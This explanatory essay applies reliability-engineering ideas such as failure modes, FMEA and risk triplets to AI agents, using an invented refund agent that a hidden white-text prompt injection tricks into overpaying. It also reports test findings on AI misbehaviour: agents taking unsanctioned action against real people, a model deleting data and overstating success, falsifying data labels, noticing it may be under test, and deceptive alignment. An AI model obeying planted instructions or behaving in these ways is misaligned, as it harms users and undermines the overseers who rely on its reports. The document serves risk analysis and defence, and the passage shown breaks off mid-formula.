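# Failure modes and risks: how a way of failing differs from the likelihood and severity that make it matter

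## What the terms mean

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail. A risk is a possible course of events that ends in harm, together with its likelihood and the severity of the harm. Reliability engineers have long kept lists of failure modes. Risk analysts also need to know the likelihood and severity to decide which failure modes deserve attention first. People use "risk" for both failure modes and risks in everyday speech and in much of the writing on artificial intelligence.

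An invented example shows the difference between a way of failing and its likelihood and severity. A shop runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text. The agent answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Its instructions allow it to refund up to $100, and anything larger needs a member of staff. A customer sends a complaint about a broken lamp, with a line below it in white text on a white background that orders a $900 refund. The agent obeys the hidden line and pays. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

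The failure mode is that the agent acts on an instruction planted in a customer's message and pays out more than it is allowed to. That description holds whether the agent handles real money or play money in a test environment, and whether such messages arrive ten times an hour or once in ten years. To describe the risk, one also has to say how often these messages arrive and how often the agent obeys them, what happens to the money next (the payment software might refuse the sum, or the bank might reverse the transfer), and who loses money and how much.

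### Failure, fault and cause

Whether the agent failed depends on its requirements. A payment of $900 is a failure under the agent's $100 limit, but it might have been good service under a limit of $1,000. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required". In *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of lecture slides on reliability theory, Rausand gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If it takes longer, it has failed, even though it did close.

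The word "loss" fits less well, because the agent lost no ability that day. It would probably have obeyed the same line a week earlier. Engineers wrote these definitions with hardware in mind. For example, Electropedia's entry *failure* (2020), which refers to the "termination" of an ability, includes a note that the concept does not apply to items made of software only. Khlaaf's definition in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which follows a vocabulary of software engineering, fits better. It also counts as a failure a system's inability to perform within specified limits, whether or not the system was ever able to do so.

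A failure is an event, whereas a fault is a state. Electropedia's entry *fault* (2015) defines a fault as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state". In hardware the failure usually comes first. When a pump's seal bursts, for example, the pump has a fault from then on. In software the fault is in the program from the start, and a failure follows when the program runs into it. Rausand calls a fault systematic if it stems from design or installation and no breakdown precedes it. The agent's readiness to follow instructions in a customer's text is a systematic fault, and the $900 payment is the failure it produced. Such a failure is also systematic, because it follows from the design or training and can recur whenever its conditions return, however new the equipment is.

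Electropedia's entry *failure cause* (2024) describes the cause of a failure as the "set of circumstances that leads to failure". Those circumstances can originate in the specification or the design. Here they include the way developers trained the model and the shop's decision to let one program both read strangers' messages and move money. Electropedia's entry *failure effect* (2015) allows for consequences both inside the failed item and beyond it, such as a wrong entry in the agent's own record of the case and then money missing from the shop's accounts.

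### Mode and mechanism

The failure mode sits between cause and effect, but the term is not always used consistently. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, gives the classic definition of a failure mode as "The manner by which a failure is observed." It adds that the mode generally describes how the failure occurs and what impact it has on the equipment's operation, so even the classic definition overlaps slightly with the effect.

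The standard's definition of a failure mode does not cover risk. Severity has a separate entry, as does criticality, a relative measure that combines the consequences of a failure mode with its frequency. An engineer using these definitions could fully describe a failure mode without knowing whether it would ever happen.

In strict reliability engineering, a failure mode is what an observer finds, and a failure mechanism is the process that produces it. Rausand's example is a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. Its failure modes are no output, too little output, too much output, and output that fluctuates too widely. Some data sources list corrosion as a failure mode, which Rausand calls "wrong". Corrosion is a mechanism, because it may explain why the pump delivers too little but does not describe a lost function. MIL-STD-1629A has no separate entry for mechanisms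 and puts physical and chemical processes under "failure cause". Electropedia's 2015 entry for *failure mechanism*, since marked obsolete, included logical processes as well as physical and chemical ones, so it could apply to software.

By this standard, the refund agent's failure mode is "pays out more than its limit", and the mechanism is that it mistakes a customer's text for an instruction. The opening description combined the two in one sentence, which Rausand would presumably reject.

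Writing on AI often does the same, or mixes modes and mechanisms in one list. Microsoft's (2026) taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents, updated after a year of red teaming (staged attacks on deployed systems), includes injection and memory poisoning. Both are things an attacker does to an agent, so they are causes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists shortcut learning and hallucination together as failures of models. A user can observe hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods fluently, but shortcut learning is a mechanism by which a model picks up a superficial cue that happens to go with the right answer.

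Sources outside AI research also differ on what counts as a failure mode. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Failure Mode* gives the example of a motor-driven pump that fails to run because of "different failure modes such as a seized shaft or faulty circuit breaker". Rausand would call "fails to run" the mode, and the seized shaft and faulty breaker its causes. The difficulty is partly that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the item. A seized shaft is a cause of failure for the pump as a whole, but seizing is a failure mode of the shaft itself. Likewise, "takes customer text for an instruction" is a mechanism if the item is the refund service, and a failure mode if the item is the language model inside it.

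AI researchers can separate how a system fails from how likely and severe the failure is. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined the errors of a system that checks patients' prescriptions, and found 178 instances of failure in 148 patients. It distinguished failure reasons, the underlying causes, from failure modes, the observable ways the system failed. A clinician then separately rated the harm each instance could do, on a scale from none to death, assuming that someone would carry out the system's recommendation without further review. The rating is therefore a judgement of severity, and does not account for how often a doctor would have caught the mistake.

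There is a practical case for keeping mode and mechanism together. "Pays out too much" describes both an agent that follows hidden instructions and one that adds the postage twice, but fixing the arithmetic would do nothing against hidden instructions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) therefore defines two incidents as belonging to one failure mode if the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent both. This test is useful for sorting incidents, but the result depends on which mitigation one has in mind. A hard cap of $100 in the payment software would stop the overpayment caused by the hidden instruction and any miscalculated payment above that limit, so the two would again count as one failure mode.

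The most useful description of an AI system's failure mode states what goes wrong and, separately, how it happens. Neither part includes the failure's likelihood or severity.

### Five meanings of "risk"

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard does not require a failure. An agent with access to a bank account is a hazard even when everything works. Khlaaf argues against AI developers who equate safety with a system doing what its makers intended, because a system that meets its specification can still hurt people. She also criticizes writing about AI for using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably.

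"Risk" is the most ambiguous of these terms because it has several accepted meanings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five that are common across disciplines. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as lung cancer in smokers. It can also be the cause of such an event, as when smoking is called a health risk. In a third sense it is a probability, such as the risk of about 50% that smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life. The other two meanings are more technical. All five also apply to the refund agent, illustrated here with invented figures.

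| Meaning of "risk" | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| 1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur | "Overpayment is a risk with this agent." |
| 2. The cause of such an event | "Hidden instructions are a serious risk." |
| 3. The probability of such an event | "The risk of a $900 overpayment is one in ten thousand conversations." |
| 4. The statistical expectation value of such an event | "The risk is nine cents a conversation." |
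| 5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities | "We have measured the rates, so this is a decision under risk." |

Under the first two meanings, it is correct English to call a failure mode such as prompt injection "a risk". Both meanings are qualitative, so a speaker can use them without any idea of how often the failure happens. They also correspond to the two parts of a failure mode. What an observer sees, such as "overpayment", is a risk in the first sense, and how it comes about, such as "hidden instructions", is a risk in the second.

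Confusion arises when a writer uses "risk" in one of the first two meanings and a reader takes it in the third or fourth. A company that publishes a list of forty "risks" of its new model may only have written down forty ways the model could go wrong. Readers will reasonably suppose that someone has judged these forty likely or harmful enough to matter, but the first two meanings don't imply that anyone has.

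Risk analysts have tried to settle on one meaning of "risk". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. After four years the committee gave up, and its final report suggested that each author define risk in their own way and explain the definition. The word is ambiguous in French too, where *risque* also denotes the source of harm, which English calls a hazard (Electropedia, entry *risk*, 2013). According to the Stanford entry, linguistic evidence indicates that the technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how people outside the field talk, so asking speakers which meaning they intend looks more promising than correcting them.

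### Pairs and triplets

The most influential attempt at a precise definition predates the committee's surrender. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from an ocean. The ocean is a hazard. Someone who tries to cross it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one. The water is the same in both cases. What differs is the ship, which Kaplan and Garrick treat as a safeguard, and they express the idea as a symbolic equation:

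risk = hazard / safeguards

This shows that adding safeguards reduces risk but never brings it to zero, and it isn't meant for numerical calculation. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

For numbers, Kaplan and Garrick turn to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. Its probability is *p* and its consequence, the measure of damage, is *x*. A risk is then the whole set of triplets:

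R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

In a footnote they define a hazard by leaving out the middle term, which gives a set of pairs:

H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}

Three scenarios involving the refund agent show how a hazard differs from a risk. In the first, the agent obeys a hidden instruction and the shop loses $900. In the second, it obeys the same instruction, but the payment software blocks the payment and a clerk loses ten minutes. In the third, the agent follows the shop's careless refund policy exactly, so there is no failure, but a customer claims $100 on each of fifty fictitious orders. Together, the three scenarios and their consequences describe a hazard. They describe a risk once someone assigns a probability to each, such as one in ten thousand conversations for the first.

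A failure mode is only one step in a scenario. The same mode appears in the first and second scenarios, which cause very different amounts of damage, and it is absent from the third, which causes the most damage.

The triplets also show how a safeguard like the *Queen Elizabeth* reduces risk without removing the hazard. Suppose the shop adds the $100 cap to its payment software. The agent obeys hidden instructions as often as before, so a test of the agent alone would show no improvement, but the cap moves nearly all the probability from the first scenario to the second.

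The ocean example works if the scenario is "the vessel sinks and a passenger drowns", because then only the probability (*p*) changes between rowboat and liner. But if we count everyone aboard, the consequence (*x*) changes too, since a sinking liner can kill far more people than a sinking rowboat. Kaplan and Garrick's own definition accounts for this better than their equation does, and this is one reason they insist that risk is probability *and* consequence, whereas many others multiply the two into a single figure.

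The probabilities in a triplet also depend on what the person assessing the risk knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have denied that reaching into it was a risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Similarly, a shop that has never heard of hidden instructions would leave the first two scenarios off its list. Kaplan's later restatement guards against this in principle by requiring the set of triplets to be complete, or at least to include all the important scenarios.

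### Two ISO definitions

Standards bodies define risk more briefly, and two of their definitions compete. One, in Guide 51, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same definition. According to a note in Guide 51, the probability includes people's exposure to a hazardous situation, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the shop, these would be the number of conversations in which the agent can pay out, the chance that it overpays in one of them, and the chance that somebody stops the transfer in time. The frequency of a failure mode measures at most the second of these.

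ISO 31000, a 2018 standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether positive, negative or both. By this definition, the chance that the agent clears the backlog of complaints a month early is a risk. The definition suits a board of directors that wants to weigh good and bad prospects together, but it suits safety work badly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer Guide 51 for AI. They note that many experts reject the inclusion of good outcomes. Their more important objection is that ISO 31000 concerns the risks an organisation faces, while advanced AI can also harm people outside the organisation.

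Suppose the hidden line makes the refund agent send another customer's refund to the attacker's account. Under Guide 51, the customer's loss is damage to property and counts regardless of whose objectives it affects. Under ISO 31000, the shop's assessment includes the loss only to the extent that the shop has made her interests one of its objectives or fears for its reputation.

Guide 51 has a gap too, because its list of harms covers only damage to health, property and the environment. The list doesn't clearly cover the damage if the hidden line extracts her home address instead of her money, and it leaves out damage to a court or an election. Defining harm as damage to people, property, institutions or the environment would close the gap without changing the rest of the formula.

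## Finding and describing failure modes

Someone has to identify and describe a failure mode before anyone can judge its likelihood or severity. Engineers often do this with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they examine a system piece by piece and record how each piece could fail, why, and what would follow. The US Department of Defense issued a standard for FMEA in 1980, replacing a 1974 standard for ships and another from 1977. According to the 1980 standard's foreword, probably the greatest complaint about such analyses was that they did little to improve designs, mainly because analysts did them too late or worked apart from the designers.

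### Filling in one row

An FMEA starts from what the system should do. The analyst writes down each function, its limits, and what would count as a failure.

An analyst following the standard can then list the parts of the system and ask how each might fail, or list its outputs and ask how each might go wrong. Listing outputs suits systems whose parts nobody can tell apart, and a language model is nearly such a system. Training set the values of its billions of numerical parts, and Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no complete blueprint of its internal logic.

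To find the failure modes, the analyst checks every function against a list of typical failures. An item may operate too early, fail to operate when it should, work only intermittently or fail to stop, and its output may disappear or get worse. For example, the refund agent might pay before the customer has returned the goods, ignore a valid claim, approve a claim it refused the day before, or pay again because the first payment was slow to confirm. It might also stop partway through a case or get the amount wrong.

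The hidden instruction fits this checklist badly. The agent made the $900 payment because it followed the wrong person's order, not because it miscalculated, so the item for wrong sums only loosely applies. Only the last item, for any other failure specific to the system, clearly covers this case, and an analyst who just ticked off the standard conditions would probably have missed the failure.

For each mode, the analyst then records the probable causes, the effects at three levels, and how an operator would notice the failure. A complete row for the hidden instruction looks like this, assuming the shop has not yet put a cap in its payment software.

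| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Refund valid claims of up to $100; pass larger ones to staff |
| Failure mode | The agent pays more than $100 without approval, because it takes text in a customer's message for an instruction from the shop |
| Conditions | The agent can issue refunds while it reads a message from outside the shop that contains an order |
| Causes | Training left the model unable to separate instructions from other text reliably; the shop lets one program both read messages and move money |
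| Local effect | The agent requests a $900 payment and marks the case as settled |
| Effect on the refund service | The payment software sends the money |
| End effect | The shop loses $900, and more if the sender tries again |
| Means of detection | None at the time, since the agent's log shows an ordinary refund; the monthly accounts reveal the loss |
| Existing safeguard | The bank may reverse the transfer if someone asks in time |
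| Possible remedy | A $100 cap in the payment software |

The effects form a chain, and an effect at one level is often the failure mode at the next. For example, the $900 request is an effect of the language model's mistake, but an analyst studying the whole refund service would treat it as the failure mode.

The standard calls for the detection entry to describe what the operator would see, including signals that look normal or are plainly wrong. This is hard in the shop because the main signal is a log that the agent writes itself. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends that when a human has to approve an agent's action, the on-screen summary should come from the underlying commands, not the agent's own description. A log that staff rely on to catch overpayments should come from the underlying commands too.

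Under the standard, the analyst normally treats each failure as the only one in the system. But if nobody can detect a failure, the analyst must also consider what a second one would do. For example, if the monthly check of the accounts also fails, the sender can repeat the trick for a whole quarter. This exception matters for safeguards too, because the shop loses money only if a cap has silently stopped working and the agent also obeys planted orders.

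The row does not include likelihood. The standard's own form has a column for severity, based on the worst potential consequence, but ranking failure modes by severity and probability together is a separate task.

### What makes an entry useful

Suppose the analyst had written "the model is unreliable" as the failure mode. The entry would be too vague to act on, even though most people who have used a language model would agree with it. It leaves out the conditions under which the agent fails, so a tester wouldn't know what inputs to try. No test could prove it wrong either, since a single bad answer in a million would seem to confirm it. The only remedy it suggests is a more reliable model. The analyst couldn't fill in the effects, because "unreliable" covers both an agent that refuses valid claims, which annoys customers, and one that obeys planted instructions, which loses money.

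The entry in the table avoids these problems. A tester can send the agent a hundred complaints with planted orders and a hundred without, and count the payments above $100. The entry also shows that the same program reads strangers' messages and moves money, which suggests where a remedy could go. Microsoft similarly advises users of its list to ask whether each failure mode can occur in their own system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

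An entry can also be too specific. "Obeys white text in complaints about lamps" states its conditions, and a tester could check it in an afternoon. But it may lead the shop to filter only white text, and the next attacker will hide the instruction another way. The failure depends on the agent reading text from strangers while it has the power to pay.

The analyst has to decide how finely to divide the list of failure modes. "Pays the wrong amount" could be one row or four, because the agent might obey a planted order, add the postage twice, pay again after a slow confirmation, or lose track of its $100 limit in a long conversation. The agent is the same either way, so the length of the list doesn't measure how dangerous the system is.

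Whether an analyst merges failure modes affects what the shop notices. The cap of $100 per payment stops the planted order for $900, but it lets through a $60 refund that the agent pays twice. An analyst who had merged both into "pays the wrong amount" could write "cap installed" beside the row and assume the whole problem was solved.

Splitting can also go too far for some purposes. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2025 Microsoft whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes six new security failures of AI agents. In one, an attacker corrupts an existing agent. In another, the attacker adds a malicious agent to a group, and in a third, a malicious agent poses as a trusted one. The whitepaper lists the same potential effects for all six, from bad decisions to harm to users. Someone who only wanted to know what could happen might merge them. An engineer needs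 to keep them separate, because checking each agent's identity can expose an impostor but does nothing about a genuine agent that has taken in bad instructions.

### Three recent lists for AI systems

A shop that wants to analyse its refund agent can start from published lists of failure modes. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts fifteen failure modes of LLM applications into three groups of five, covering reasoning, input and context, and the surrounding system and its operation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, published in September 2026, contains an "AI-FMEA" with twelve rows, from drift in the incoming data to test systems that escape their test environment. The whitepaper by Bryan and colleagues has the longest list of the three, with 27 entries for agents alone. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that only agents can have from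 older ones that agents make worse. The whitepaper continues work that began with a 2019 list for traditional AI systems, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

The lists help with different columns of the FMEA table. Vinay's is most helpful for explaining why failures go unnoticed. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, the earliest part drops out and the model carries on without those instructions or any error signal. The refund agent could lose track of its $100 limit this way after a customer has written at great length, even without an attacker. However, some of the fifteen entries describe causes rather than failure modes. "Ambiguous or incomplete prompts" come from users, and "cost-driven degradation" follows when an operator saves money with weaker models or shorter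 inputs.

The AI-FMEA comes closest to the military worksheet. For unsafe actions by an agent, it lists causes such as excess permissions and the lack of any way to undo a step, warning signs such as attempts to act outside the agent's scope, and controls such as an independent gate in front of every action. But it has no column for effects, even though FMEA stands for "failure mode and effects analysis". The omission is understandable, because effects depend on what a system is connected to, and a general list can't cover every case. The shop would have to fill them in. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* itself mentions a consultancy's report to the Australian government with references that didn't exist, and an airline's chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Both systems produced false statements, with quite different consequences.

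The evidence behind the entries varies. Vinay relies on other researchers' studies, and the AI-FMEA draws on published research and incident reports. Bryan and colleagues interviewed people who build agents, reviewed code and designs, and tried to make systems fail. They also included agents that nobody had built yet, so some of their entries were predictions. Microsoft later reported that a year of staged attacks on deployed agents had confirmed some predictions and falsified others. Its summary doesn't name the falsified ones, so readers can't use it to cross them off the 2025 list.

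None of the three lists gives a likelihood for each entry. Vinay cites a few rates from other sources, for example that repeated runs on multi-step reasoning tasks can diverge by more than 20–30%, but does not attach one to each mode. The AI-FMEA deliberately gives no rates. It uses incident reports only to sort causes, because a report describes one failure and leaves out how many times the system worked. Bryan and colleagues often explain why a familiar failure poses an "increased risk" in agents, but they give reasons, such as the agents' greater autonomy, rather than figures.

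Their one experiment shows why a general list of failure modes could hardly include likelihoods. They planted a false memory in an email assistant and then sent it ten messages that should have triggered the memory. The attack worked four times. When they instructed the assistant to consult its memory more often, the attack worked more than 80% of the time. An apparently sensible change to the configuration had more than doubled the rate of the same failure mode. Both rates also apply only after an attacker has planted the memory, so neither is the likelihood that an ordinary user will encounter the failure.

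Microsoft's later update does mention frequency, reporting that its testers got past human approval "at very high frequency", for example by wearing people down with requests. This is useful to anyone who relies on a human to approve payments, but it describes only how often skilled attackers succeeded when they tried.

### Random and systematic failure

Khlaaf objects to applying FMEA to AI models at all. Her paper dates from March 2023, before any of these lists, but the objection applies to all of them. Hardware engineers know what each part should do and can measure how often parts fail at random, for instance when radiation disturbs a circuit. But software failures are systematic. Her example is a program in which two threads, or tasks that run at the same time, wrongly use the same variable. Until somebody changes the design, the program can go wrong whenever the timing is unlucky.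 In her view, measuring the random failures of such a program is technically infeasible, and trying to do so doesn't help uncover the design error.

She also objects that an analyst who goes through a system component by component will miss failures that emerge only when the components interact. Machine learning makes both problems worse, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

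The US Department of Defense's standard contains the sentence "This standard does not apply to software," which might seem to settle the matter in Khlaaf's favour. Engineers do use the term "software FMEA", but she warns that it typically refers to programmable controllers and similar low-level devices, and may have misled AI researchers who borrowed the method.

The FMEA itself, however, uses no failure rates to describe a mode, and the standard counts design defects among the possible causes. The assumption of random failure enters with the rates used in the criticality analysis, a separate task that ranks the modes. Even there, an analyst who has no measured rates can use rough levels of probability. Khlaaf's argument is therefore a strong objection to applying the rate-based calculation to the components of an AI system as if they were bearings or resistors, but a much weaker one to the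 row for the refund agent, which describes a systematic failure throughout.

Touzet and colleagues adapted FMEA to advanced AI in December 2025, and their worked example also concerns a systematic failure. The component is the training meant to align a system with its developers' intentions, such as training on human ratings. The failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", meaning roughly that the system only appears to share its developers' goals. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody asked for. The columns of an FMEA can describe this failure even though nothing wears out.

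However, it is not much better as an entry than "the model is unreliable". It lists no conditions, gives a tester nothing to look for, and omits the steps between the training process and economic or physical damage. When Touzet and colleagues extend the example with a criticality analysis, they rate its occurrence "Low but non-zero" without citing a measurement. The example is only an illustration in a table of techniques, but it shows how easily an analyst can go from describing a failure to estimating its probability without new evidence.

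Khlaaf's point about interactions is more convincing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician believes it and makes the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed. The military standard does tell analysts to look for failures at the interfaces between items, so an FMEA could contain this case. But somebody would have to consider the whole service, including the technician, to add it.

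Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treat a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and look for commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked. Khlaaf recommends STPA, while Touzet and colleagues list it beside FMEA and note that analysts of complex systems often combine several techniques. The two papers differ less than they first appear to, because Khlaaf accepts FMEA for hardware components within a larger assessment, and Touzet and colleagues don't propose to rely on it alone.

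FMEA is still useful for listing and describing AI failures, but hardware failure rates don't carry over to AI, and neither does one of the usual remedies. The military standard's first example of a design safeguard is a redundant item, such as a spare pump that takes over when the main one breaks. If the shop sets up a second copy of its agent to check the first one's payments, the copy reads the same hidden line and has the same weakness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. A cap in the payment software is a better second safeguard because it doesn't read the message.

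A systematic failure need not happen every time, however, so it makes sense to ask how often it occurs. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early version of an auditing agent 220 times on synthetic documents and graded the problems on a severity scale adapted from FMEA and a military safety standard. One defect in how the agent's stages fitted together appeared in every run. The consequences of such defects varied widely from run to run, and 24% of the findings from monitors that compared runs were critical. A fixed design flaw can therefore produce failures that look random to anyone who sees only the results. The study covered a single system with known defects, so its figures may not hold for other agents. But the pattern fits the refund agent, whose constant weakness causes failures only when customers send certain messages.

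### What the list leaves out

Bryan and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and a year later Microsoft added seven categories. Some reflect technology that had spread in the meantime, such as agents that operate a computer through its screen. Microsoft created another, "goal hijacking", by splitting an older entry, because the 2025 list had not distinguished taking over an agent from quietly redirecting its goal. Microsoft also says that its testers found failure modes that nobody had anticipated.

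More testing may not complete a list of failure modes, because one failure can hide another. Boston and colleagues planted errors in some of their documents to see whether the monitors would detect them. The monitors could not tell those documents from the clean ones, because the system's own defects hid the difference. A team in that position has to fix the failures it knows about before it can find the rest.

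Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic who distrusts every risk analysis on the grounds that any list of scenarios is finite and the real danger lies in the ones nobody thought of. They answer by adding a scenario called "other", which contains everything not already on the list. This makes the list complete by definition but leaves open how much probability "other" deserves. They think experience, such as a long record of operation without surprises, has some bearing on this.

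That answer depends on people's ability to judge how much they have left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested that ability using the example of a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Their full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

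People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 failures in 100 to "all other problems" and another 39 to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. When the researchers removed those three branches, the 39 failures should have moved to "all other problems", for a total of about 47, but people who saw this shorter tree put the figure at only 14. A different short tree left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. "All other problems" should then have reached 61, but participants put it at 23. They had spread most of the missing failures over the remaining branches.

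The researchers compared groups with each other, not with garage records, so the experiment doesn't show which estimates were closest to the truth. But the estimates can't all be right, and people hardly noticed when something as familiar as a flat battery was left out. Experienced mechanics also failed to account for what was missing. People estimating the unlisted failures of an AI agent, which is far less familiar than a car, will probably do no better.

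The same study found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches, which gives the analyst another reason to be careful about splitting. A shop that copies all six new security failures from the 2025 whitepaper into its table, next to a single row for misunderstood instructions, may worry too much about attackers and too little about ordinary misunderstandings.

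The shop should still keep a row for "other", where staff can record incidents that fit nowhere else. This row does poorly on the tests for a useful entry, since nobody can name its conditions or test for it, but some remedies still work on it. The $100 cap applies to the payment whatever led the agent to request it, so it also blocks large overpayments that happen in ways nobody has thought of.

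## Estimating how often a failure mode occurs

If a tester sends the refund agent one complaint with a hidden instruction to pay $900, and the agent pays, the tester knows that the failure mode exists but not how often it will occur in service. The agent might obey every such instruction, or the tester might have found the one wording in ten thousand that works.

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a failure mode during routine testing to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent works alone on a security task. Over 122 runs with seven models, agents took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One such incident proves that agents can do this, but it is harder to estimate how often they do, because the runs mix seven models and two networks, and most people never use a model for anything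 like a cyber test.

A failure rate needs a denominator, which is the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened, and a description of the uses those occasions represent. Suppose the tester sends the refund agent 200 messages with planted orders and it obeys 20 of them, a failure rate of 10%. If one customer conversation in 1,000 contains such an order, the agent overpays in 0.01% of conversations. With 2,000 conversations a day, the shop loses money about once every five days. A critic could quote 10% and the vendor 0.01%, and both would be correct because the first is a share of planted orders and the second a share of all conversations.

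The numerator also depends on what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation built from 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. The new model, GPT-6 Astra, redid the last turn of each task with simulated tools, and a monitoring program graded the result. The monitor flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 13.62% for milder misbehaviour, such as overstating success. Either figure could be reported as Astra's rate of misbehaviour in these tasks, but the second is more than 200 times the first.

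### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the shop retrains its agent and tests it on 300 independent planted orders, and the agent obeys none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests with no failures is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 such tests, the bound is about 1%. That may be low enough for a small shop, but it allows up to 100,000 failures a day in a system that people use 10 million times a day.

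| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day within the bound, at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound means that an agent with a failure rate above 1% would fail at least one of the 300 tests at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. It is also not a forecast, because the agent's failure rate may be zero, which would also produce 300 clean tests.

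The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and tests of AI systems often aren't. If the tester wrote 30 different orders and sent each one ten times, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than 30 would, because the failure is systematic, so an order that failed to fool the agent once will probably fail again. With 30 independent tests, the bound is nearly 10%. AISI's 122 runs, spread over seven models and two networks, average fewer than nine per combination. Nine runs without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 28%.

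Larger samples allow finer conclusions. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% upper bound on the rate with the second prompt is about 0.015%.

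Even so, Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Its testing period was short, and in about half the samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, another 20,000 runs of the same test would lower the bound but provide no more evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

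### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The zero-failure bound uses very little of the information a tester could collect, because it treats every clean result alike even though some may have been close calls. For example, a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can produce a refusal 999 times and a payment once.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use close calls to predict failures that have not yet occurred. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour, called the query's elicitation probability. Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A test of 1,000 queries will rarely include the worst query in 100,000, so the researchers measure how fast the highest probabilities grow as the number of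 queries increases, and extend that trend to larger numbers of queries.

If the chance that the worst message succeeds is written as 10⁻ᵏ, the method assumes that *k* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. In an invented example with the refund agent, the tester measures a *k* of 4 for the worst of 100 messages and 3 for the worst of 1,000, so the factor is three quarters.

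| Number of messages | *k* | Chance that the worst message succeeds on one try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

A tester who had sent each of the 1,000 messages once would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 messages will probably include one that causes a failure one time in 50.

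In the paper's notation, each query with elicitation probability *p* gets a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

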